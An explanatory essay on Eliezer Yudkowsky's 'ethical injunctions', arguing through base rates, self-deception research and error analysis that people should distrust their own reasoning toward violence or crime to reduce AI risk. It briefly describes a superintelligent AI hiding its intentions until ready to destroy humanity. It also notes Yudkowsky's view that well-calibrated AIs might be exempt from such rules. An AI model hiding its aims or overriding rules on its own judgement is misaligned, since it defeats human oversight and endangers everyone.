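# Ethical injunctions against trusting one's own reasoning toward drastic acts for AI safety

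## What an ethical injunction is, and the argument it is meant to stop

An ethical injunction is a rule against doing something even when one has concluded that it is right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned that advanced AI may wipe out humanity, described the idea in a series of essays in October 2008. He argued that certain conclusions come from an error far more often than from a sound argument, so a person who reaches one of them should not act on it. People in the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, campaigners and donors working to prevent harm from AI, apply the idea mainly to the conclusion that the danger from AI justifies "drastic acts", meaning violence, sabotage, fraud or other serious lawbreaking, either to prevent a catastrophe or to pay for preventing it.

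### The argument from expected value

The case for a drastic act starts from consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. People can't be sure of an act's consequences beforehand, so consequentialists usually compare acts by expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A one-in-ten chance of saving fifty people has an expected value of five lives saved, so it ranks above saving four people for certain.

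Extinction makes the sums very large. About eight billion people are alive. Suppose, purely for illustration, that some crime would lower the probability of AI killing all of them by one hundredth of a percentage point, say from 10% to 9.99%. Then the gain is

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000 expected lives.

The harm of the crime, perhaps one death, is small by comparison. Ordinary doubt about the plan does little to change this result. A plotter who gives the crime only a one-in-a-thousand chance of having this effect, and otherwise expects it to change nothing, still calculates that it would save 800 lives in expectation. Counting future generations makes the total much larger. Hilary Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that reducing the probability of such disasters by even a tiny amount could plausibly score very highly in expected value. She concludes that reducing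 these risks should plausibly be a top priority. That conclusion is far from a justification for crime, but the plotter starts from the same calculation.

This calculation depends on how much the crime cuts the risk, not on how high the risk is, so a person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can run the same numbers as a person who puts it at 95%. The same calculation can also produce a loss. If the plotter admits two chances in a thousand that the crime backfires and raises the risk by the same hundredth of a point, alongside the one chance in a thousand that it helps, the expected gain of 800 lives becomes an expected loss of 800. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay written to dissuade people from violence, makes the same point that a rise in risk matters even to someone who thinks extinction 98% likely, since a rise to 99% would be a catastrophic loss. The result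 therefore depends on a very small change in risk that nobody has measured and whose direction the plotter has guessed.

In *The Hinge of History*, Peter Singer (2021) warned that viewing present problems in terms of extinction risk can make them seem almost insignificant while justifying almost anything that improves the odds of survival. The essay, which Common Dreams (2021) republished, compares this to Marx's vision of communism as the goal of all history, which gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes. Singer added that he did not suspect any present writer on the subject of condoning atrocities. The comparison is loose, but in both cases a large enough end seems to justify any means.

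In disputes about AI, the argument comes up mostly as a taunt that if AI safety people believed their own warnings, they would be attacking data centres, and that their restraint proves they are not serious. *Terrorism is bad actually*, a blog essay by a writer sympathetic to AI safety, puts the share of such remarks made in good faith at roughly zero. Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) describes opponents who go further and conclude that the belief in extinction must be false because someone might use it to argue for unlawful force. He calls this deranged, and the inference seems invalid, since what a machine can do does not depend on how people might react to the news. The taunt is harder to dismiss. It assumes that anyone who sincerely believes the warnings and judges acts by their consequences would have to conclude that the attacks are justified, and many people who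 are not trying to score a point seem to find that plausible. An ethical injunction is one way to reject that assumption without changing the estimate of the danger.

### Why some people think the risk is high

The argument is most persuasive to people who expect disaster. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers reports that in 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% chance to something like human extinction from advanced AI in three versions of the question, and 10% in a fourth. If that outcome means everyone dies, a 5% chance amounts to 400 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Critics dispute the figures, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and complain that speculation about extreme outcomes draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and lost privacy.

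Forecasts of lesser disasters are much higher than forecasts of extinction, and the two should not be confused. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050.

Yudkowsky thinks the risk from AI is far higher than the median researcher does. He and Nate Soares made their case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarizes in three premises. The first is that a superintelligent AI, one much more capable than any human, could destroy humanity if it wanted to. The second is that it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect. The third is that all existing plans for preventing this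 will fail.

The premises rest on an account of how companies build these systems, which Yudkowsky outlines in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Engineers write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system talks like a person, rather than designing the system as they would a bicycle. Nobody can tell from the numbers what the system will do. Methods of control that work on weaker systems may therefore fail on much stronger ones. Engineers normally learn from such failures and try again, but here they may not get a second chance, because a system able to kill everyone might also be able to hide its intentions until it was ready.

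A forecast that depends on several premises can be near-certain only if each premise is. If each of three premises has a 95% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 86%. At 60% each, it is about 22%. Much of the disagreement over extinction is about how likely each premise is and whether the list is complete. The reviewer in The Argument finds two more premises that the book relies on and barely defends. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also thinks the matter is open.

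The injunction doesn't depend on settling any of this. Even 22% would leave a person very frightened, and Yudkowsky's rule is meant for frightened people who have done the arithmetic.

### The answer of 2008

Yudkowsky's formula was that you should never murder an innocent person who has helped you, even if it is the right thing to do, because you are far more likely to have made a mistake than to be in a situation where the murder really is right. The web page that collects the essays, *Ethical Injunctions*, uses the example of bank robbery, which one should not commit even with a plan to give the money to a good cause.

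Yudkowsky meant the phrase "even if it is the right thing to do" to sound strange. It seems like a contradiction, but people can only decide what is right by using their own judgement, and a mistaken conclusion that robbery would do good feels exactly like a correct one. A rule that allowed robbery when it is right would therefore, in practice, allow it whenever it seems right, and Yudkowsky thinks most of those cases are mistakes. He does not claim that true exceptions never occur. Similarly, some ticket wins every lottery, but buying tickets is a poor plan because the buyer cannot tell which one will win.

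He gives two reasons for expecting mistakes. The first is that humans run on what he calls corrupted hardware, meaning that they are biased when they judge their own reasons for breaking rules, especially when breaking them brings power. The second is that some kinds of act are black-swan bets, which usually bring a small gain but occasionally fail enormously, for reasons the person choosing did not account for.

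An ethical injunction resembles a deontological rule, which binds whatever the consequences of breaking it in a given case. The standard example is "Do not kill innocent people." A person who keeps it as an injunction and a person who keeps it as a deontological rule both refuse to kill, but they justify the refusal differently. Many deontologists hold that killing the innocent is wrong in itself. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky writes that he tries to abide by such prohibitions but does not believe that they are right apart from their consequences. He argues that people who let themselves reason that the end justifies the means get terrible results, given the brains they have, so a person who cares about results should not reason that way. He calls this reflective consequentialism, which means choosing rules of conduct by their consequences, given that the person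 following them reasons badly in known ways. Its opposite, naive consequentialism, means deciding each act by one's own direct estimate of its consequences, with no allowance for bias, side effects or the value of keeping rules.

Scott Alexander's *What Deontological Bars?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the theory of bias. It describes "constraint consequentialists", who try to improve the world except where doing so would break a hard rule, or "deontological bar". His example is a rule against assassinating elected leaders. For any leader, some gun owner will always think the leader's policies are killing people, so without the rule every leader would face constant assassination attempts.

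The choice of justification matters because the calculation that came to 800,000 lives persuades people who already judge acts by their consequences. Telling them that murder is simply wrong assumes the point in dispute. They can keep their moral theory and still follow Yudkowsky's argument, which requires only an honest estimate of how often people who reach that kind of conclusion are right. That is a factual question, and he could be wrong about it.

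### Three reasons for refusing violence

People who reject violence over AI often give several reasons together. *Terrorism is bad actually* mentions "the obvious deontological reason" in passing, then adds a philosophical one, that civilisation depends on settling conflicts with words, and a pragmatic one. Three claims are worth separating: that violence is wrong in itself, that it would not work, and that nobody should trust the reasoning that led them to favour it. The second, the efficacy argument, is that violence would not stop dangerous AI and would make stopping it harder. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* relies on this argument throughout, and *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* mostly relies on it too.

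Alexander's assassination case shows how easily the efficacy argument is confused with distrust of one's own reasoning. One explanation of the rule is that the would-be assassin is wrong about the consequences, since he expects a better government and would get instability or tyranny. The other grants that he might be one of the rare people who can correctly predict an orderly succession. But far more people believe they can do this than actually can, and he has to ask which group he is probably in.

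Two imagined cases distinguish the injunction more clearly from the efficacy argument and from the belief that killing is wrong in itself. In the first, a plan of violence really would prevent extinction. The efficacy argument does not rule the plan out, because the plan works by assumption. The belief that killing is wrong in itself still forbids it. The injunction forbids it too, because the planner knows only that the plan seems to work, and bad plans also seemed to work to the people who made them. In the second case, the planner is a mind whose estimates are reliable and which power does not corrupt, so the injunction no longer applies. Yudkowsky accepts this, and would not endorse "the end doesn't justify the means" as a principle for a society of AIs that make well-calibrated estimates. Someone who believes killing is wrong in itself would see no reason to exempt those AIs.

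The efficacy argument has a weakness as a safeguard because it depends on predicted consequences, which anyone can dispute. A reader of *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* promptly disputed its premise that states would have the upper hand in any contest of force. A person whose only objection to violence is that it fails has some incentive to keep looking for a version that succeeds. The injunction is meant to stop that search, or at least to stop the person from acting on its results. The efficacy argument also supports the injunction, because every unforeseen way an attack could backfire is an example of what a plotter is likely to have overlooked.

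Yudkowsky has used both. In 2008 he wrote about untrustworthy brains. In 2026 he answered a tweet in which a supporter of faster AI development goaded people worried about extinction toward violence. He only briefly mentioned the reply that such people may have morals, because some readers would find it unconvincing, and chose "It would not work" as the answer for everyone. He seems more likely to have been looking for a reply that most readers would accept than to have changed his mind.

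### The main dates

- October 2008: Yudkowsky publishes the essays, among them *Why Does Power Corrupt?* on 14 October and *Ethical Injunctions* on 20 October. Their examples include murder, bank robbery and the seizure of power.
- November 2022: FTX collapses. The cryptocurrency exchange's founder had been a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible by evidence and calculation. Several posts of 10 to 13 November on the movement's online forum, one of them a declaration that fraud in its service is unacceptable, link back to *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*.
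- 29 March 2023: Yudkowsky (2023), in *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough*, an article for TIME, calls for a worldwide ban on training the most powerful AI systems, which states would enforce by airstrike on a rogue data centre if they had to. Some critics accuse him of inciting private violence, which he denies.
- April 2026: An attack takes place at the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. On 13 April Yudkowsky publishes *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

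## Corrupted hardware: why people misjudge their own case for breaking rules

In Yudkowsky's essays, the idea that people misjudge their own reasons for breaking rules began on 14 October 2008, when he asked why rebels who overthrow a corrupt ruler so often come to resemble him. He thinks many of them were sincere at the start rather than lying about their intentions, and he guesses that most of the original Communist revolutionaries really wanted to help the workers. He explains that natural selection would favour such sincerity.

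### How a sincere belief can serve the believer

Yudkowsky imagines a tribe of early humans where a man with power takes several wives and gives his children more than their share of the meat, and so leaves more descendants than his rivals. Nobody will make him chief if he announces that he wants power for this, and hiding the plan is risky because people are not perfect liars. A man who honestly believes that the present chief is corrupt and that the tribe needs a new one has nothing to hide. He never plans to cheat anyone, but once in charge he finds power pleasant, and it seems only fair to him that he should have some reward for his trouble.

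A day later, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* generalized this story. People believe they are acting for the good of others, but other evolved tendencies lead them to benefit themselves. The revolutionary cannot catch this by examining his motives, because they are good. He also sees it as a plain fact, rather than an opinion he might check, that the tribe would be better off with him in charge.

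A strong feeling that it would be right to seize power is weak evidence that someone would rule well. People who went on to rule well presumably had that feeling, and so did people who became tyrants. If it is about equally common in both groups, it can't help anyone predict which kind of ruler they would become.

Yudkowsky describes a mild case from his own life. A reporter had written an unfair article about him, and while drafting an account of the experience, he realised that he could tell only his own side and make the reporter look bad, and that nobody would challenge him. Before he had even considered whether to do this, the thought gave him a rush of pleasure, which he compares to the pleasure of discovery or altruism. It took a few minutes to fade. He thinks people can resist the temptation, and cites George Washington, who refused a crown. But he warns people who have resisted it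 once not to conclude that they can now be trusted with unchecked power.

The evolutionary story is speculative, and Yudkowsky lets readers call it a just-so story. He also raises a serious objection to it. Hunter-gatherer bands tend to be fairly egalitarian, and the adult men stop any one of them from rising too far above the others, so the chief with many wives may be the wrong picture of the past. He replies that people plainly enjoy power over others, and that this must have some evolutionary explanation. His reply is reasonable, but it supports an evolved taste for power better than it supports the more specific claim that sincere concern for the group evolved as a route to power.

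Other explanations don't depend on an inherited bias of this kind. A commenter in the later thread *[SEQ RERUN] Why Does Power Corrupt?* suggests that rulers come to believe in their own bad ideas because the people around them always agree. That would make organised opposition a good remedy. A reader of the original essay asked whether the rulers' ideals were often harmful to begin with. Long before he held power, Stalin might have agreed that preserving communism was worth sending opponents to camps. If so, power only gave him the chance to act on that belief. This possibility matters more for AI than the story of the corrupted chief, since a person planning a drastic act usually has no power yet and may never get any.

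*Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* also has a gap in its argument. It proposes rules against cheating to seize power and against murder, even for the good of the tribe, but the story about chiefs explains only the rule about power. For the wider prohibitions, Yudkowsky mentions "some historical statistics" on what happens when people reason in these ways, but he doesn't supply any. Someone who attacks an AI company isn't normally trying to seize power, so the case against trusting him needs evidence of a broader bias.

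### The trolley problem

Philosophers commonly challenge rules against killing with a thought experiment. In the version that Yudkowsky discusses, a train is about to hit five people, and the only way to save them is to push one innocent person into its path. By stipulation, the push will work and nothing else will, so someone who refuses because his judgement might be wrong seems to have missed the point.

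Yudkowsky rejects the stipulation. He says that a person running on corrupted hardware "can't occupy the epistemic state" that the philosopher wants them to imagine. However sure they feel that the push is necessary, a thought experiment can't give them a kind of certainty that humans don't have. Yudkowsky's exemption for AIs that power does not corrupt applies here too, but he refuses to extend it to himself.

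He then admits that this looks to him like a dodge. He thinks the world is harsh enough that it is fair to make people consider such cases. His example is criminal law, where whatever standard of proof lawmakers adopt determines how many innocent people will be jailed in order to catch the guilty, even if nobody has written the number down. Lawmakers can't avoid that choice by pleading that their judgement is unreliable.

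Even after this admission, the reply shows why a confident answer to the puzzle should not carry over to a real plan, though it doesn't show that pushing would be wrong if the facts were as stated. In the puzzle, the act is certain to work, there is no alternative and nothing else will follow from it. A real plotter has to estimate all of these, and his bias can distort each estimate. Readers of the essay noticed that the philosopher R. M. Hare had drawn a similar distinction decades earlier. Hare contrasted an "archangel", who has full knowledge and no bias and can work out the best act each time, with ordinary people, who do better by following good general rules.

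One reader asked what happens when the number of lives at stake grows from five to five hundred, or to some unimaginably large figure. Another answered that huge stakes make it even more important not to rely on a plan that merely seems likely to work. But huge stakes also make it much worse to refuse a plan that would have succeeded, so the answer holds only if mistaken plans tend to do damage on the same scale, for example by making the catastrophe more likely, rather than just failing to help.

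### Consequentialism "one meta-level up"

Yudkowsky describes "the end does not justify the means" as consequentialist reasoning "at one meta-level up". A would-be bank robber asks whether this robbery would do more good than harm. Yudkowsky wants him to ask what happens when people decide whether to rob banks by weighing the good and harm themselves.

To show that the rule depends on the bias, he imagines creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimate the harm that their self-interested acts do to others. They would need a rule telling them to benefit themselves even when it seems to hurt the group. Without it, they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. It would be as prudent for them to accept an occasional selfish mistake as it is for a human to pass up a theft that really would have done some good.

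The right rule therefore depends on which way people err. Yudkowsky says the people he has seen arguing their way out of ordinary ethics always want more lenient rules. If their mistakes were random, some of them should want stricter ones. The pattern suggests a bias toward leniency, but he is likely to hear mainly from people who want permission for something. Plenty of others, such as vegetarians, reason their way to stricter rules than their neighbours follow, and Yudkowsky says he made his own ethics stricter than the ones he grew up with.

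A reader of the essay suspected an opposite bias, against drastic acts. Suppose that killing 10,000 people gave a 10% chance of saving a million. The expected number of lives saved is 100,000, ten times the number killed, yet a decent person recoils. The reader wondered whether corrupted hardware is just a respectable excuse for avoiding the calculation, since nobody wants to think of himself as a mass murderer. That seems plausible, and it probably explains some of the argument's appeal. But people who recoil don't usually end up planning attacks. Aversion to killing has already failed to stop those who have decided in favour of an attack, so it's a poor guide to the errors they are likely to have made.

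### Experiments on self-deception

Parts of the evolutionary story can be tested. If it's right, people should come to believe things they would benefit from having others believe, and the belief should make them more convincing. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argued in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. A person who believes his own false claim shows none of the signs of conscious lying. He also avoids the mental effort of keeping up a lie, and he may face milder punishment if others find out.

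Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the idea in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). They gave 288 people an intelligence test, put them in groups of four and privately asked each person how likely they were to have scored in the top two. They paid people in a way that rewarded honest answers. Half the participants had already learned that they could earn €15 later by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well.

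Exactly half of the participants were in the top two of their groups, so accurate answers would have averaged 50%. People who knew nothing about the later meeting averaged 57.8%, while those who expected to persuade others averaged 62.0%. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and it was no longer significant when one unusually modest person was removed from the comparison group. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with 400 new participants and found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4% (p = 0.006).

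The second half of the experiment tested whether confidence convinces others. Before the meetings, each persuader got feedback on the test that was wrong a quarter of the time, so some became more confident purely by chance. For each percentage point of extra confidence, interviewers rated their chances of a top-two score about a third of a percentage point higher.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overestimated their performance more when they expected to persuade someone. Participants gathered information in a way that tended to bring them good news, and the resulting confidence made them more persuasive. Von Hippel was one of the researchers, so the study was not a fully independent test of his theory. In a study outside the laboratory, *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, observers overrated people who overrated themselves and underrated those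 who underrated themselves. This is only a correlation, and some of these people may have based their opinion of themselves on how others treated them.

These experiments are about flattering beliefs, but a plotter's important beliefs are about the world, so debating tournaments come closer to his situation. The organisers randomly assign teams to argue for or against a motion. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), a post by researchers who surveyed the debaters, explains that this is useful because people ordinarily choose which side to argue, so nobody can tell whether arguing changed their minds. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, found that debaters became more confident in the position they had to argue, and that their beliefs about the relevant facts shifted to fit it. The effects were smaller than in the laboratory, but they persisted after an hour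 of exchanging arguments with the other side, and when the reward for accuracy was ten times as large.

That result suggests that people who argue for a living may talk themselves into more certainty than their evidence supports. They include campaigners who have spent years telling audiences that AI will kill everyone and executives who have spent years telling investors that it won't. The result also gives a reason to doubt that someone planning a drastic act can correct himself just by hearing the other side or by caring deeply about being right.

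### Bias without personal gain

People also distort evidence when they have nothing to gain. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, judging evidence by whether it supports a conclusion one already favours. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and the other finding that it does not. Each group found the study that agreed with its view more convincing and criticised the other.

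This finding has held up fairly well. In 2019 Peter Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments on political bias, with more than 18,000 participants, and found a moderate tendency to judge the same information more favourably when it suited one's politics. The tendency was about equally strong among American liberals and conservatives. The 1979 paper also reported that the students' opinions became more extreme after they read both studies, but later researchers have had much more trouble reproducing that result.

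None of these experiments involved anyone deciding whether to kill, and the shifts in the self-deception experiments were only about four to six percentage points. A bias that small would not, by itself, make most conclusions in favour of violence wrong. For most of them to be wrong, either the bias must be much larger when people are frightened and committed to a cause, which is plausible but hard to test ethically, or justified violence must be so rare that even a small bias would produce more false cases than true ones.

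### Whether power corrupts

The evidence on power itself is weaker. The *Economist* (2010) reported on research by the psychologists Joris Lammers and Adam Galinsky into why powerful people break rules they impose on others. *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (2010), which they wrote with Diederik Stapel, describes five studies that briefly made people feel powerful or powerless. In one, the people who felt powerful condemned cheating more strongly and also cheated more. Stapel admitted in 2011 to fabricating data in other work, so independent replication matters more than usual here.

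The last of the five studies is the most relevant to a revolutionary. It found the reverse pattern in people who felt they had no right to their power, who judged themselves more strictly than they judged others. This fits Yudkowsky's story badly, since it suggests that a usurper who knew he was a usurper might be careful. But Yudkowsky's revolutionary sincerely thinks he deserves to rule, so he would probably behave like the people who felt entitled to their position.

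Power may also attract people who would behave badly anyway. In *Does power corrupt?*, acotra argues that Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, is an example of a corrupt person gaining power rather than of power corrupting someone, because his billions changed him very little. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay on revolutions similarly objected that it treats everyone as having much the same psychology, when people differ and institutions select among them. If selection explains most of the bad behavior by powerful people, a typical person has less reason to fear that power would change him. He would still have to work out whether he is typical, and seriously planning a crime for the good of humanity is some evidence that he isn't.

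### The attacker who expects to lose everything

Yudkowsky's explanation centres on a bias toward one's own advantage, but many drastic acts don't obviously benefit the person who commits them. An early commenter on his 20 October essay said that he would have killed Hitler in 1942 even if babies had died in the attack. He argued that corrupted hardware didn't seem to explain this conclusion, because acting on it would have made the SS far more likely to torture him to death. A present-day attacker who expects to spend his life in prison could likewise argue that self-serving reasoning would have led him to a more comfortable conclusion.

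The objection is a good one, and the attacker's sincerity doesn't answer it, because Yudkowsky's revolutionary was sincere too. Yudkowsky's own account contains a partial reply. He stresses that people do not calculate how to leave the most descendants. They act on inherited tendencies that used to have that effect, whether or not those tendencies still help them, much as people crave sugar even when it is bad for them. A man could therefore be moved by a desire to be the tribe's hero even when acting on it will kill him. But if selfish and self-sacrificing acts both count as signs of corrupted hardware, the theory can explain anything, so it needs separate evidence that self-sacrificing attackers want something for themselves.

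In *Fully Committed*, a 2009 paper on suicide bombers, the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues argued that one motive underlies the many reasons researchers had listed for such attacks, including honour, revenge and loyalty to a leader. They called it the quest for significance, meaning the wish to matter and to have other people's respect. Humiliation, failure or a chance to become a hero can make this wish urgent. They later added that a cause has to offer a story in which violence earns respect, and that friends who share the cause have to confirm that story. On this account, a man who expects to die can still expect to gain something he badly wants, such as being remembered with honour.

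Katarzyna Jasko, Gary LaFree and Kruglanski tested part of this in *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism* (2017), using records of 1,496 people in the United States who had committed ideologically motivated crimes. Offenders were more likely to have used violence if they had failed at work, been rejected by other people, or had radical friends. Having radical relatives was not linked to violence in the same way. Because the study compared violent offenders with non-violent ones, it does little to explain why most people who lose a job or a partner never commit a political crime.

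The timing of the rewards also matters. A person who decides to become a martyr can enjoy feeling like one immediately, while prison or death is still some way off. Yudkowsky's rush of pleasure came from imagining power he never used, and imagined heroism may work similarly. Another reader told the would-be assassin of Hitler that such things are easier to say now than when people had to fear the SS. A third recalled a manager who thought ordinary Germans should have stood up to Hitler, but who would not tell her own boss that her project was running late, though she risked only her bonus.

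This research counters the claim that a self-sacrificing attacker can have no personal motive, but it doesn't show that his conclusion is false. Firefighters and peaceful protesters may want significance just as much, and nobody thinks this makes them wrong about fires or injustice. The motive is a reason for distrust only if it makes people overrate dramatic plans compared with dull ones. That seems likely, since lobbying a legislature rarely makes anyone look heroic, but the records of offenders don't measure it. The research also applies better to someone who writes a manifesto and expects admirers than to a secret saboteur who hopes nobody will ever learn his name, though the saboteur might still want to matter in his own eyes.

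Motivated reasoning better explains the errors of a saboteur who expects no reward. The students who read about the death penalty gained nothing from their bias except the comfort of having been right, and someone who has believed for years that only drastic action will work can misjudge the evidence in the same way. But this bias can favor any belief, so a committed pacifist will be just as quick to find fault with evidence that violence works. Motivated reasoning therefore gives people a reason to distrust any conclusion they are attached to. A special rule against violent conclusions needs a further reason, such as how rarely violence is justified or how much damage a mistake would do.

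## How likely an argument for violence is to contain an error

If violence is very rarely the right choice, most conclusions in favour of it could be wrong even if people judged the case for it almost without bias. Screening for a rare disease has the same problem. A test that wrongly flags 1% of healthy people gives 10,000 false positives per million healthy people, which may far outnumber the people who are ill. Similarly, Yudkowsky's claim that a conclusion in favour of murder is more likely to be a mistake than a discovery would be true if murder were so rarely right that people wrongly concluded in favour of it more often than they rightly did.

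### A calculation with illustrative numbers

Nobody has measured the quantities in this calculation, so the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose people seriously consider violence for a good cause in a million situations, and it is the right choice in 100 of them, or one in 10,000. Suppose also that a person in one of those 100 situations recognises that violence is right 90% of the time, and that a person in any other situation wrongly decides in favour of it 1% of the time (the false-alarm rate).

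The million situations then produce 90 correct conclusions in favour of violence and 9,999 mistaken ones. All of these people think their reasoning is sound, but only 90 out of 10,089 are right, or 0.9%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

P(violence is right | he concludes that it is) = (0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.009.

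If a person raised false alarms only 0.1% of the time, about 8% of his alarms would be right. To have an even chance of being right, he would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 11,000. Recognising all 100 true cases instead of 90 would hardly help. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would raise his chance of being right only from 0.9% to 1.0%.

The table shows the chance that a conclusion in favour of violence is right under other assumptions, with the 90% recognition rate unchanged.

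| How often violence is the right choice | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 case in 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 case in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

As a rule of thumb, the conclusion that violence is justified is probably wrong whenever false alarms are more common than true cases. Yudkowsky's claim can hold even if people reason well most of the time. In the main example, they reach the right answer in about 99% of situations, yet nearly all of those who choose violence are mistaken.

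A careful person might check his reasoning a second time. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, passing both would raise his chance of being right from 0.9% to about 45%. But he would be checking with the same information, fears and biases, so he would probably make the same mistake.

Very few people who worry about AI have attacked anyone, so their false-alarm rate may be tiny, but a rare conclusion can still be wrong most of the time. If only one person in 100,000 who considers violence decides in favour of it, then at most one in 100,000 correctly recognises a need for it. The chance that this one person is right still depends on how common correct decisions are relative to false alarms. The number of attacks also leaves out people who decided that violence was justified but did nothing, perhaps because they didn't trust their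 conclusion.

Intelligence may not reduce false alarms much either. *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* discusses the finding that terrorists were disproportionately well-off and college-educated, and that many were engineers. People who have been fooled several times by clever arguments learn that being unable to refute an argument isn't enough reason to believe its conclusion, a habit the essay calls epistemic learned helplessness. It suggests that a very able engineer may never have been fooled this way, and so may have no defence against a good argument for terrorism. This is speculation, and the essay mentions other explanations, such as engineers being used to questions with one right answer. Still, it suggests that following arguments well and knowing when to distrust them are different skills.

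### When the argument itself is wrong

A person can check every step of an argument and still miss a reason why the whole of it fails. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined this problem in safety reports on particle accelerators, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. If a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that is only the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. To allow for a flaw, they write X for the disaster, A for the argument being sound and ¬A for its being unsound:

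P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is also one in a thousand, then the total chance of disaster is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

The formula works for a plot too. Let X now mean that an attack would do more good than harm. Suppose the plotter is 99% sure of this if his argument is sound, but gives the argument only a 20% chance of being sound. If it isn't, he is back to whatever he would have believed without it, say the 1 in 10,000 from the first calculation. His total confidence should be

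0.99 × 0.2 + 0.0001 × 0.8 ≈ 19.8%.

Improving the details of the plan until he is 99.99% sure would raise this only to 20.0%, because his confidence in the conclusion can't rise much above his confidence in the argument.

Scott Alexander describes the same distinction as confidence inside an argument versus confidence outside it. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. He would be much less sure than that, because people who build such models make serious mistakes far more often than once in a billion attempts. Although a mistake could also have made the figure too low, Alexander argues that any doubt about the model should move him back toward 50%, roughly the chance he would have given before seeing it. Doubt about an argument for political murder should move a plotter back toward a much lower figure, since he presumably thought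 such murder was wrong until the argument convinced him otherwise.

Alexander also quotes a creationist who put the odds against a living cell forming by chance at 10 to the power of 4,478,296 to one, and concluded that a creator must have made it. His multiplication is probably correct, but he assumed that the only alternative to a creator is parts coming together completely at random. The calculation that gave 800,000 expected lives has a similar weakness, because it depends on the assumption that the crime would lower the risk.

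Serious flaws are common even where people take great care. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, according to studies that Ord and colleagues collected, and about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals, according to one statistical model. The true rate of serious flaws should be higher, since many bad papers are never retracted. An American accelerator had run for five years before anyone noticed a gap in the argument for its safety. The argument relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people can only ever observe that their own planet has survived. The corrected calculation still found the risk to be very small.

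Not every serious error leads to violence, so the false-alarm rate is lower than these error rates. Suppose that one serious error in ten leads to violence. A person who makes a serious error in one case out of ten would then have the 1% false-alarm rate assumed above. To have an even chance of being right, he would have to make a serious error in fewer than about one case in 1,100. That is roughly the lowest of the adjusted retraction rates for biomedical papers, and he would have to match it on a question where he can't run an experiment.

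*Probing the Improbable* recommends that other people repeat the calculations and that a second team try to prove the first one wrong. A plotter can't easily arrange either, since he has to keep his plan secret from nearly everyone who would object to it. He may show it to a few friends, but he is likely to choose ones who already agree with him.

The false alarms in the first calculation already include flawed arguments, so reducing the 0.9% again for the chance of a flawed argument would count the same errors twice.

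### How long arguments lose strength

The case for an attack usually depends on several beliefs all being true. A plotter might have to believe that companies will soon build a dangerous AI, that it would kill everyone, that no lawful effort will stop them, that his attack would delay them, that other people would use the delay well, and that the public reaction wouldn't cancel the benefit. The chances multiply, so if each belief is 90% likely to be true, the probability that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or 53%. At 80% each, the probability is 26%.

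An argument with many steps can have a serious chance of error even if each step is very reliable. A paper that supported the safety of the American accelerator used about 30 steps to put the chance of one kind of disaster at less than two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues point out that a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, more than a million times the paper's figure for the chance of disaster.

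This way of reasoning can go badly wrong. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for president and gave him a 2% chance, but Trump won. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Six stages at 50% each give a 1.6% chance overall, but a candidate who has survived the first three has shown strengths that make him more likely to survive the rest, so the later probabilities should be much higher than 50%. People who break an event into stages also tend to forget other ways it could happen, and are reluctant to call any stage nearly certain.

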